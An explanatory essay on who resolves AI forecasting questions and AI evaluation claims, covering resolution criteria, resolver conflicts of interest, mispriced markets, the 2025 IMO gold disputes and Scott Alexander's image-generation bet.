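# Who decides the outcome when AI forecasts and AI evaluations come due

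## What has to be decided, and why the judge's interests matter

Forecasters now put probabilities on many future events in artificial intelligence, such as when a company will release a model, what score a system will reach on a test, or whether a laboratory will report a dangerous capability. Some forecast on a platform such as Metaculus, which collects probabilities from its users and scores them for accuracy. Others trade on a prediction market such as Polymarket, where people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the event. In both cases, once the event has happened or the deadline has passed without it, somebody has to rule officially on whether it happened. That ruling is the question's resolution, and the person, group or mechanism that makes it is the resolver.

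Someone also has to rule on AI developers' evaluation claims, which state that a system reached a certain score, lacks a certain capability or poses a certain level of risk. A reader deciding whether to believe such a claim is in much the same position as a trader waiting for a payout, because both depend on a judge who often stands to gain from one answer over the other.

### The parts of a forecasting question

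A simple case is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), which opened on 27 February 2025 and drew 393 forecasters. Metaculus ruled it Yes on 8 August, before the planned closing date of 29 November. There was little to dispute because OpenAI had released a model with that name, but the question still needed all the parts that a harder one needs.

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that define what counts as Yes, No or another answer. Metaculus calls them "akin to a legal contract", because they fix in advance what forecasters are predicting and how they will earn their scores. If the background text on the question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. For a question about a model release, the criteria have to establish, for example, whether a closed beta counts as a release and whether a product called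 GPT-5.5 belongs to the next generation.

The criteria usually name a resolution source, which is the page, dataset or body where the resolver looks up the answer. For a product announcement, the obvious source is the company. But what the source shows can differ from what happened. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives an example in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on the site of the venture investor a16z crypto. A contract on when a US government shutdown would end used the Office of Personnel Management's website as its source. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money. On Metaculus, by contrast, administrators will try to replace a source they judge defunct or inadequate with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids it. Forecasters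 therefore have to know beforehand whether the source is only evidence of the answer or defines it.

Sometimes no answer fits, and the resolver annuls the question, cancelling it so that nobody wins or loses. Metaculus rules a question Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. It scores neither. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked the same question about several successive years. The 2024 version resolved No, the 2025 version resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 version. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

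Prediction markets have to handle the same problem after people have already traded. On Manifold, a site that runs on play money, a ruling of N/A reverses every trade in the market, including profits that a trader took months earlier by selling. Polymarket's contracts allow an "unknown" ruling that splits the payout 50–50 and, as *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains, a "too early" answer that resets the process without paying anyone. Each of these rulings helps some traders and hurts others. An annulment, for example, takes winnings from traders who were about to win and refunds those who were about to lose, so a resolver with an interest in the outcome can gain from it as well as from a false Yes.

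The last part is the payout. In a Yes/No market, a Yes contract typically pays one dollar if the ruling is Yes and nothing if it is No. Open interest, the total value of the positions still waiting for a ruling, is a rough measure of how much someone could gain by manipulating the ruling.

### Evaluation claims have the same parts

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 80% on a programming test. The test is supposed to support that claim, and a grader, either a person or a program, rules on the result by marking the answers. Like the criteria in a forecasting question, the test set-up (the tools, prompts, time and computing budget the model gets) helps determine the result, because the same model can pass under one set-up and fail under another.

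Forecasters' winnings can also depend on an evaluation claim. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* pays according to the best reported score on that test. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the question follows the latest official version, and if no results for 2026 appear, it resolves as ambiguous. OpenAI's decisions about what to test and publish can therefore affect whether there is a result to rule on.

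A forecasting platform publishes the criteria before anyone knows the answer, and the resolver is usually someone other than the forecaster. But an AI developer can run its own tests, see the results, and only then write the claim, choose which test counts and announce the verdict. For claims about risk, it also holds much of the evidence that could prove it wrong. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the labs themselves control what outsiders hear about safety incidents.

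### Obtaining an answer and checking it

Every ruling involves producing a candidate answer and deciding whether it should stand. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, use this division to sort the systems that prediction markets rely on. A candidate can come from an automatic data feed, the platform's own staff, or members of the public who earn a reward for proposing it. The decision can rest with the staff, a vote, or a vote backed by a higher authority.

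Separating the job of proposing an answer from the job of checking it is useful because the two fail in different ways. Proposed answers are often wrong for simple reasons. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues observed concerned answers proposed before the specified time, and almost any competent check will catch those. A check that someone has bought or captured is much worse, because many systems have no later step to correct it. Neither job protects against a corrupted source. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that an oracle (the system that brings outside facts into a market) can report its source faithfully while someone manipulates that source.

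In a recent case from mathematics, different people proposed an answer and checked it, and a third party is still withholding its ruling. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had found every step valid.

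The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but the million-dollar prize for it remains unpaid. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. Whether anyone would prove the hypothesis in 2026 is therefore settled, while whether the institute would award the prize is still open, so a forecaster's result depends heavily on which question they answered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

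Checking also takes time. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to rule carefully on 100 questions, and each one took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that pace, their full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Most of the designs that platforms have tried check only disputed answers, partly to save this time.

### What a judge can have at stake

A stake is anything a resolver or participant gains or loses from the ruling. The simplest example is a bet. When the true outcome of a market becomes clear, contracts on the losing side trade near zero, and Liu and colleagues observe that anyone able to influence the ruling can buy them cheaply and have them redeemed at full value. Someone who bought 100,000 such contracts at two cents each would spend $2,000 and collect $100,000 from a false ruling. The problem existed before crypto, and Hall notes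 that the committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted, and so whether credit default swaps pay out, consist of major participants in that market.

A judge can give up this stake by staying out of the market. *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?* allowed its author, if no clear result appeared, to resolve the question to a personal estimate of what AI could do. The author promised not to trade in the market. If only a market's creator or the creator's close friends can know the answer, Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* allows the market to be ranked only if the creator makes a similar promise, gives friends no inside advantage, and says at the outset what evidence will settle the question.

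A reputational interest is harder to give up. Someone who has publicly predicted whether AI will do something by a certain date has an interest in the ruling even with no money on it. For example, in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader observed that the decision lay with Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose own predictions the market was testing. Reputation can also give judges a reason to rule fairly. A platform that rules carelessly loses users, and a forecaster who twists a ruling in front of the people who bet on it may lose more standing than they would have by admitting their forecast was wrong.

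A judge has a commercial interest when the ruling affects its business. In late 2025, traders put more than $59 million on whether Polymarket, which hosted the market, would launch its US platform by the end of the year. The company had quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed over whether that made it "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the outcome went to a blockchain vote. An AI developer that reports its own test scores has a similar interest in the result, because customers and investors read it.

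The party being judged may also fund the judge. An outside evaluator may take fees or computing credit from a developer, or depend on it for early access to the next model. Unlike someone with a bet on the outcome, the evaluator isn't paid for a particular verdict. The pressure is less direct, and would probably affect which tests the evaluator agrees to run and how bluntly it reports the results.

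Any of these interests makes a judge's mistakes more likely to favor one side, but it doesn't prove that a ruling is wrong.

### What an unreliable judge does to a price

A one-dollar Yes contract pays according to the ruling on the event, so traders have to forecast the ruling. People still commonly read the contract's price as the probability of the event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that traders have a reason to buy if they think the event likelier than the price implies and to sell if they think it less likely, so the price settles around what they collectively believe.

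Let p be the probability that the event happens. Let a be the probability that the resolver rules No when the truth is Yes, and b the probability that the resolver rules Yes when the truth is No. A Yes contract then pays out in two ways. The event can happen and the resolver can get it right, with probability p(1 − a), or the event can fail to happen and the resolver can get it wrong, with probability (1 − p)b. The fair price is the sum:

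price = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening (p = 0.05), and the judge seldom misses a true Yes (a = 0.02) but wrongly declares Yes in a fifth of the cases where nothing happened (b = 0.20). The fair price is then about 0.24. Correct Yes rulings contribute 0.049 of that, and mistaken ones contribute 0.190, or nearly four fifths. A newspaper quoting that market would report the event's chance as 24% instead of 5%.

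With the same judge, an event that is 90% likely would trade at about 0.90, and nobody would notice a problem. The distortion is worst for improbable events, which matters for AI because some of the most important questions concern catastrophes that most forecasters consider unlikely. An outsider cannot correct for the distortion from the price alone, since a 24% event with a perfect judge would also trade at 0.24. Hall calls the result a "murky mix" of the event's probability and traders' beliefs about the resolver. Nechepurenko (2026) makes the same point in *Price as Focal Point* about markets that settle disputes by token vote, where casual readers of the price cannot see the two components.

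The formula leaves out the return traders could earn elsewhere on money locked up until the payout. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that this makes real prices discounted probabilities, so even a near-certain contract can trade below a dollar. A more serious omission is that a and b are fixed, when b should rise with the open interest if a false ruling is profitable. Liu and colleagues point to a 2025 Polymarket market on a US–Ukraine minerals deal, which paid out on Yes with no qualifying agreement in place. Their proposed protocol requires the stake behind a vote to match what a manipulator could win.

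### What a wrong ruling does to a track record

When no money is at stake, a wrong ruling distorts forecasters' scores. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the ruling is No and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is Yes, which is 361 times as much. A forecaster who says 5% on a hundred questions whose correct answer is No should average 0.0025. If one of them is wrongly ruled Yes, the average rises to 0.0115.

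These effects are large next to the differences people use the score to detect. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149, a gap of 0.015. When two forecasters answer the same questions, a wrong ruling hurts both, and its effect on their ranking depends on how far apart their forecasts were. Switching the outcome from No to Yes adds 1 − 2f to the score of anyone who forecast f. That adds 0.90 for a forecast of 5% and only 0.20 for a forecast of 40%, so the better forecaster loses 0.70 relative to the worse one. Averaged over a hundred questions, that is 0.007, about half the gap between the two models.

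To see how often this happens, Bosse and colleagues had language-model agents rule on their questions and compared 100 of the rulings with the expert's. They found two wrong answers, one in each direction, and two questions that the system should have annulled. Errors that scattered mostly add noise, but when errors favor one side, forecasters who care about their scores will learn to predict the judge's rulings. With the judge from the example above, an honest 5% forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.218, while a 24% forecast has a better expected score of about 0.182.

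### The designs to compare

The simplest design is a single judge, perhaps the question's author, a bettor or a member of the platform's staff, who reads the criteria and decides the outcome. A published leaderboard or chart can supply the answer instead, which shifts the power to whoever maintains it. With dispute bonds, people post money when they propose or challenge an answer, and they lose it if they turn out to be wrong. An optimistic oracle accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenge can lead to a token vote, in which holders of a crypto token vote in proportion to their holdings. A small panel of experts can also decide. Language models can read the criteria and the evidence and rule in minutes, at little cost. Outside evaluators test a developer's claims about scores or safety, usually with whatever access the developer grants. When no one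 can check the outcome in time, some scoring rules reward forecasters by how their answers compare with other people's, so no ruling is needed.

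## How wording decides the verdict: AI at the 2025 mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal. Forecasters had been betting for years on whether an AI would reach gold, but the score alone didn't settle who had won those bets. Some forecasting questions required only that an AI reach that level, while others required a particular body to recognize the win, or a model that the public could already use.

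### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI arranged its own marking. According to an announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and finalized the scores once all three agreed. Google instead submitted its proofs to the olympiad's coordinators, who mark the students' scripts. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) calls the result "officially graded and certified" and quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points.

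Some of the people who marked the students' work objected to the word "official". Evan Chen, who marked Problem 3 in 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (posted as vEnhance, 2025) that coordinators normally prepare a marking scheme before the exam, read the scripts, and then meet each country's team leader, who argues for the students' marks. Another coordinator, writing in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, described AI company staff walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for verdicts on the spot. This skipped the marking schemes and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent. A volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". But neither account names the company with the laptops, and Dolinar did confirm Google's score by name.

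Strict marking could have changed the outcome. Both models solved five problems and got nothing for the sixth, so losing one point on any proof would have left them at 34, below the cutoff. OpenAI's proofs were especially at risk because the model wrote them in a clipped, awkward style. Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) started a discussion among users of the proof language Lean, where one participant complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. But both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the training could check them, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found no logical gaps in the five solutions.

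Checking a proof doesn't show how the model produced it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), listed ways to make the same exam much easier: give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, let the team work together, submit only the best of six attempts, or withdraw quietly if nobody succeeds. The olympiad didn't claim to have ruled any of this out. In the closing statement that a participant posted in Jiang's thread, Dolinar said that the IMO couldn't validate the methods, the computing power or whether humans had helped. So the only evidence that either company had kept to the students' time limit was its own word. Official marking mainly confirmed that the proofs were correct, which outsiders could check for themselves.

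### The argument over timing

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Google announced its own on Monday. Willison (2025) quotes both sides of the dispute over timing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the IMO Board's request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony, which it did.

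Both accounts may be accurate, because OpenAI was not part of the arrangements the olympiad had made with other companies. Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest using Lean, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, said that the companies that cooperated met IMO officials on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before the 28th. Google published a week before that date, and Hassabis said it had permission. Joseph Myers, an olympiad organizer writing in Jiang's thread, reported a general feeling among the jury and coordinators that announcing so soon was rude. He also doubted that any of the 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's scripts.

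The dispute over manners doesn't affect whether the proofs were correct. But because OpenAI chose to stay outside the process, a question that required official marking could have resolved Yes on Google's result and not on OpenAI's, even though the scores were identical.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano prediction

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about how abruptly AI will advance. In late 2021 they looked for a concrete disagreement and chose the olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, but for a slightly different prediction. He had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build a gold-winning AI, and then noticed that it required developers to release their system openly before the first day of the contest.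 To avoid losing on that technicality, he stood by 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

The Manifold market on this prediction, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolves Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Any system that meets Christiano's condition also meets Yudkowsky's, but a system built in October 2025 could meet only Yudkowsky's. Since one acknowledgement is enough, traders were betting on Yudkowsky's looser condition. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, the market would probably resolve Yes even though the two "just weren't predicting the same event". The rule also doesn't cover an AI that succeeds while both men stay silent.

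Traders had noticed the ambiguity months before the 2025 contest. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, AdamK argued that if OpenAI's o3 could solve the 2024 problems without having seen them, the bet was settled "at least in spirit". Eric Neyman pointed to the words "built before the IMO", a condition o3 couldn't meet for the 2024 contest, and bought 10,000 mana (Manifold's play money) of No. Christiano then said that only the 2025 contest would count and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

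Christiano later posted a much longer statement, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported before the contest. The AI could write formal or ordinary proofs, but had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and choose its own final answer. Nobody could adjust the AI after seeing the problems, and a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. Christiano expected companies to do their own grading and would accept a result that looked defensible, with no partial credit. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week and nothing suggested that it had adjusted the system after failing.

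By the companies' accounts, both July results meet these terms. It doesn't matter that OpenAI's result wasn't officially marked or that both models were private. The market's price rose from 45% shortly before the contest to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Manifold also ran a parallel version of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* with the same text. It annulled that version on 9 December of an earlier year, so the N/A on stored copies of the page isn't a verdict on the July results.

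Christiano had also made a narrower forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano chose Problem 6 by default. Problem 3 would count instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 Google's systems solved Problem 6, which was algebra, but failed on Problem 3, which was combinatorics, so they hadn't solved the hardest problem by this definition. They had also taken up to three days. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, and both companies' models failed on it. The 2025 results therefore count as a success on the gold forecast and a failure on the narrower one.

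Gold is also harder to win in some years than others. Epoch AI used Chen's difficulty ratings, which put five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated that low. It was therefore possible to win gold in 2025 without solving any problem that Chen rated hard. Anyone using these questions to measure AI progress would have learned more from which problems the models solved than from the medal.

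### The same result under other rules

Polymarket's 2025 market had 929 traders and about $1 million in trading volume. Under its rules, the market would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" in the olympiad by the end of the year. That wording sounds easier to satisfy than Christiano's conditions, but the rules also named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. The market would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

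Neither source was suited to what happened. The Grand Challenge was designed for openly released systems that write proofs in Lean, but both companies had used private models that wrote in ordinary language. The AIMO Prize is a $10 million competition for open-source models, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had pointed out in Jiang's thread weeks earlier that it "has nothing to do with IMO 2025". A trader could still argue for Yes, because the rules said a win at either source would be enough but didn't say one was required. The traders who set the price didn't expect that argument to succeed. In the market's last recorded trades, No cost 99.9 cents and Yes cost a tenth of a cent.

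That price would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that AI would reach gold standard in 2025. In the earlier formula, the event was almost certain (p near 1), but a No ruling despite the event was also almost certain (a near 1), so the fair price of Yes, roughly 1 − a, was close to zero.

Other platforms used similar language with different results. Under the rules of *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a small Manifold market, the AI "must win Gold" in the competition. The rules named no outside source, and the market's mathematics option resolved Yes. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* had the same weakness as Polymarket's market because it relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. Before the contest, Buzzard had worried that people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether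 an AI had met the Grand Challenge.

Polymarket opened its next market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025), on 12 November 2025, four months after the announcements had exposed the problem. It still used the same two sources and changed only the dates. Yes traded at 82 cents, but only about $6,000 had changed hands, so a few people could have moved the price. However well AI did at the 2026 contest, Yes buyers would be paid only if one of those sources showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize, or if the resolver accepted other evidence.

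The Metaculus criteria quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* defined the answer as the date on which an AI "competes well enough" to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent olympiad. The word "equivalent" means the AI doesn't need an actual medal, which the IMO gives only to students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* accordingly called both companies' golds unofficial. The July results fit the Metaculus wording comfortably, though people could still argue about whether the date should be that of the attempt or the announcement.

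Neither result counts for Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, because neither model was publicly available. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and Google was giving its model to selected testers first. A Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, required publication before the olympiad, and it stood at 5% after the July announcements.

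Then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public before the contest. According to Epoch AI, this took no extra training, only scaffolding, meaning prompts and checking steps built around the model. A reader commented on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that the published method included hints, such as trying induction on Problem 1. If the model was public in June but someone wrote the prompts after seeing the problems, it isn't obvious that a public AI won gold.

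*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* argues that none did, because the question was meant to test whether a model could solve the problems without outside information about the solutions. It says this view would be proved wrong if the same prompting strategy got the same models to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, in which case every Yes bettor would receive twice what a Yes ruling would have paid. This is a good test because nobody could have fitted the prompts to problems that didn't exist yet.

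### Criteria that aged

The olympiad questions developed problems within a few years. Metaculus's question on when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system dates from 2020 and has had longer to become outdated. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, and to score 90% on a set of language puzzles. The system must also beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

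The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so a resolver has to decide what sort of test would count as winning it. The SAT condition requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a sensible precaution when researchers put together small datasets for particular tasks, but a developer that trains on a large part of the web would struggle to prove it had complied. Few companies have a commercial reason to run the Atari test. A system could therefore be far more general than the question was meant to require and still not satisfy the criteria, because nobody had run the tests in the required form.

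### Drafting that would have helped

A fallback source would have helped Polymarket's traders most. The rules could have accepted a score confirmed by the IMO's coordinators or, if none appeared by a set date, published proofs that three named mathematicians had marked independently. They could also have specified whether the market should resolve No or be annulled if neither was available. Metaculus lets administrators replace a defunct source with an equivalent one, but that wouldn't fully solve the problem here, because both named sources still existed and measured something else. The criteria need to specify whether a win counts if it doesn't appear in the named source.

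Worked edge cases help a resolver apply a principle, as Christiano's time limit shows. Suppose a company reports that its AI solved Problem 4 almost instantly and one other problem that day in two hours, but doesn't say how long it spent on the problem it failed. Christiano would assume that the AI split the remaining 4.5 hours evenly between the other two problems, or 2.25 hours each, so he would count a two-hour solution but not a three-hour one. Where the correct grade was truly uncertain, he would resolve to a probability instead of Yes or No.

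Christiano doubted that most of these cases would come up, and writing them all out takes effort. The bigger problem was that the long statement came more than three years after the prediction, when people had already traded heavily. A clarification at that stage changes what existing positions are worth, so it works like a partial ruling. Question writers should settle the edge cases, or at least the obvious ones, before trading opens. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, for example, explicitly excluded gold-level scores on the 2024 problems or any earlier set, a rule that would have spared AdamK and Neyman their argument.

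A question's wording and its intent will still sometimes conflict, and its author should say in advance which one wins. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might count a result as a correct prediction in spirit while conceding that it failed on the wording. The market's rules didn't say how to pay out in that case. For a bet between two people who want to learn whose view of AI was better, intent is probably the right choice, since they learn nothing from a win on a technicality. Strangers trading for money can't see what the author meant, so they need the wording to decide. The author can still state what the question is meant to measure, and add a rule that the resolver will annul the question if following the wording would plainly defeat that purpose. With that rule, Polymarket's 2025 traders could have argued for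 their money back when two companies reached gold standard and neither named source was set up to recognize it.

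## A single judge: question authors, bettors and platform staff

Even when a question is carefully worded, someone may have to decide whether an event fits it. The simplest arrangement is to let one person or company decide. Manifold usually lets the question's author decide, and Metaculus leaves it to its staff. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade event contracts for real money, rules on its own contracts.

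### Manifold's authors

On Manifold, anyone can write a question, bet on it and then decide its outcome. The author picks Yes, No or a percentage in between, and the site pays the winners. Manifold lets authors use their own judgment, so they can ask things that nobody else could answer, such as whether they'll enjoy the metaverse. James Grugett, one of the site's founders, recalled that at the start "literally everyone we told this to" thought the idea was crazy.

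Manifold didn't correct bad rulings at first, and its answer in an early FAQ to what happens when an author rules incorrectly was "Nothing". Moderators can now step in, following written guidance from Manifold. If the answer is obvious and the author hasn't used the site for two weeks, a moderator may rule. An active author first gets a reminder and a day to respond. If the criteria are ambiguous and the author doesn't reply, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading, or they annul the question. Authors can't annul their own questions, which stops them from cancelling a market that is going badly for them.

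Any user can report a ruling, but moderators reverse it only if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. They let a ruling stand if it is defensible, "even if poorly". An author who gains heavily by ruling on an ambiguous question gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. After a second offense, moderators correct or annul the ruling and report the author for a possible fine or ban. These rules protect traders well from an author who declares that a model scored 80% when it scored 60%, but much less when vague criteria give a biased author more room to choose the outcome.

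An author can also profit without making a false ruling. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique by a regular user, points out that an author's subtle clarifications can cause huge swings in the price. An author could therefore buy shares, publish a clarification that raises their price, and sell before the question resolves.

In May 2023, a new Manifold user called Quinesweeper asked whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, Quinesweeper already knew that the Center for AI Safety was preparing one. Traders pushed the price from 50% down to 10%, and the next day Quinesweeper bought Yes. Some traders suspected inside information, while others feared that the question's author would rule Yes whatever happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct a false ruling, so traders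 could bet on the event without worrying about fraud.

The statement came out on 30 May, so Yes was the right answer. But by then several people who knew about it had taken play money from traders who didn't. Quinesweeper had sold all their shares after the center asked for the market's deletion, and had used an author's power over comments to hide any that might reveal the statement. A promise to reverse false rulings doesn't help traders who lose to someone who already knows the answer.

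### A bettor who judged his own win

Bettors sometimes judge their own bets, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do in the olympiad market. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. They chose five prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best available model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced an image that was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

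Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, claimed victory after judging that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts. Imagen wouldn't generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the change had made that prompt harder. Yet he refused to give an older model, DALL-E 2, credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. Each decision is defensible, but he was generous in the case that won him the bet.

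Readers objected. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, surveyed people, and most thought that one or two of the images matched the prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim in *Open Thread 245* and added it to his public list of mistakes.

Chen then became the judge for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" by the end of 2023. The community forecast was 90%. In January 2024 Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and passed it on two prompts, one fewer than it needed, so the question resolved No. Traders in a similar market were furious with Chen, but the terms required every detail, and the llama was still missing the bell on its tail. Using an outside judge removed the conflict of interest, but forecasters still had to guess how strict he would be.

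By late 2024 Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen had got three of the five prompts right, enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen and let the bet run. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reported that ChatGPT 4o had got all five right on 1 June 2025. This time Gwern confirmed the win. He accepted a doubtful basketball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint, whereas Chen's team had marked Imagen down for an orange one in 2022. The ball couldn't change the result, since the other four prompts were already more than the three needed.

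Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and made it again, all without consulting him. In his 2025 post, Alexander had written that the two agreed on the switch to robots. He accepted the complaint in *Open Thread 390* and apologized. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, granted that Alexander had won the specific bet. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he rejected the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered combining parts into wholes, a question that no judge of the five prompts could have settled.

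In his first ruling, Alexander counted two more prompts as successes than Chen's team did, and the $100 stake is unlikely to explain the difference. He had argued publicly that these problems would soon disappear, and a quick win would have been striking evidence that he was right.

### Metaculus' staff

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* reserve resolution for administrators and forbid questions that let the author or another user decide the outcome. Authors do resolve their own private questions, but forecasts on those don't count toward anyone's public score or ranking.

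The guidelines also reject any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. This keeps a small staff from falling behind. Many ordinary questions fit within that limit, but it could take days to establish, for example, whether an AI company kept to its own safety policy. A question like that is accepted only if someone decides in advance that the answer is worth the work.

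Forecasters on Metaculus can challenge the wording or the ruling by tagging the administrators in a comment. Community-elected volunteer moderators help mediate, but the administrators decide. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint about the criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. Without that rule, a forecaster could notice an ambiguity, keep quiet and bring it up only after losing.

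Administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens, when forecasters can still adjust with little harm to their scores. They can also change a ruling that was wrong on the information available at the time. The main weakness is that an appeal goes back to the staff who made the ruling.

Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, which can be a single person, for questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact. The question's criteria name the council's members, and Metaculus may choose a replacement if one becomes unavailable. A similar replacement rule could have helped Alexander when Chen stopped replying.

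### Kalshi and the Super Bowl

Kalshi resolves contracts under its own rulebook. According to Alexander's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member with good judgment decides whether an event meets the criteria. Traders bet against one another, so Kalshi doesn't profit directly when one side wins. But it still has a commercial interest in keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits, which could influence a ruling when a lot of money is at stake.

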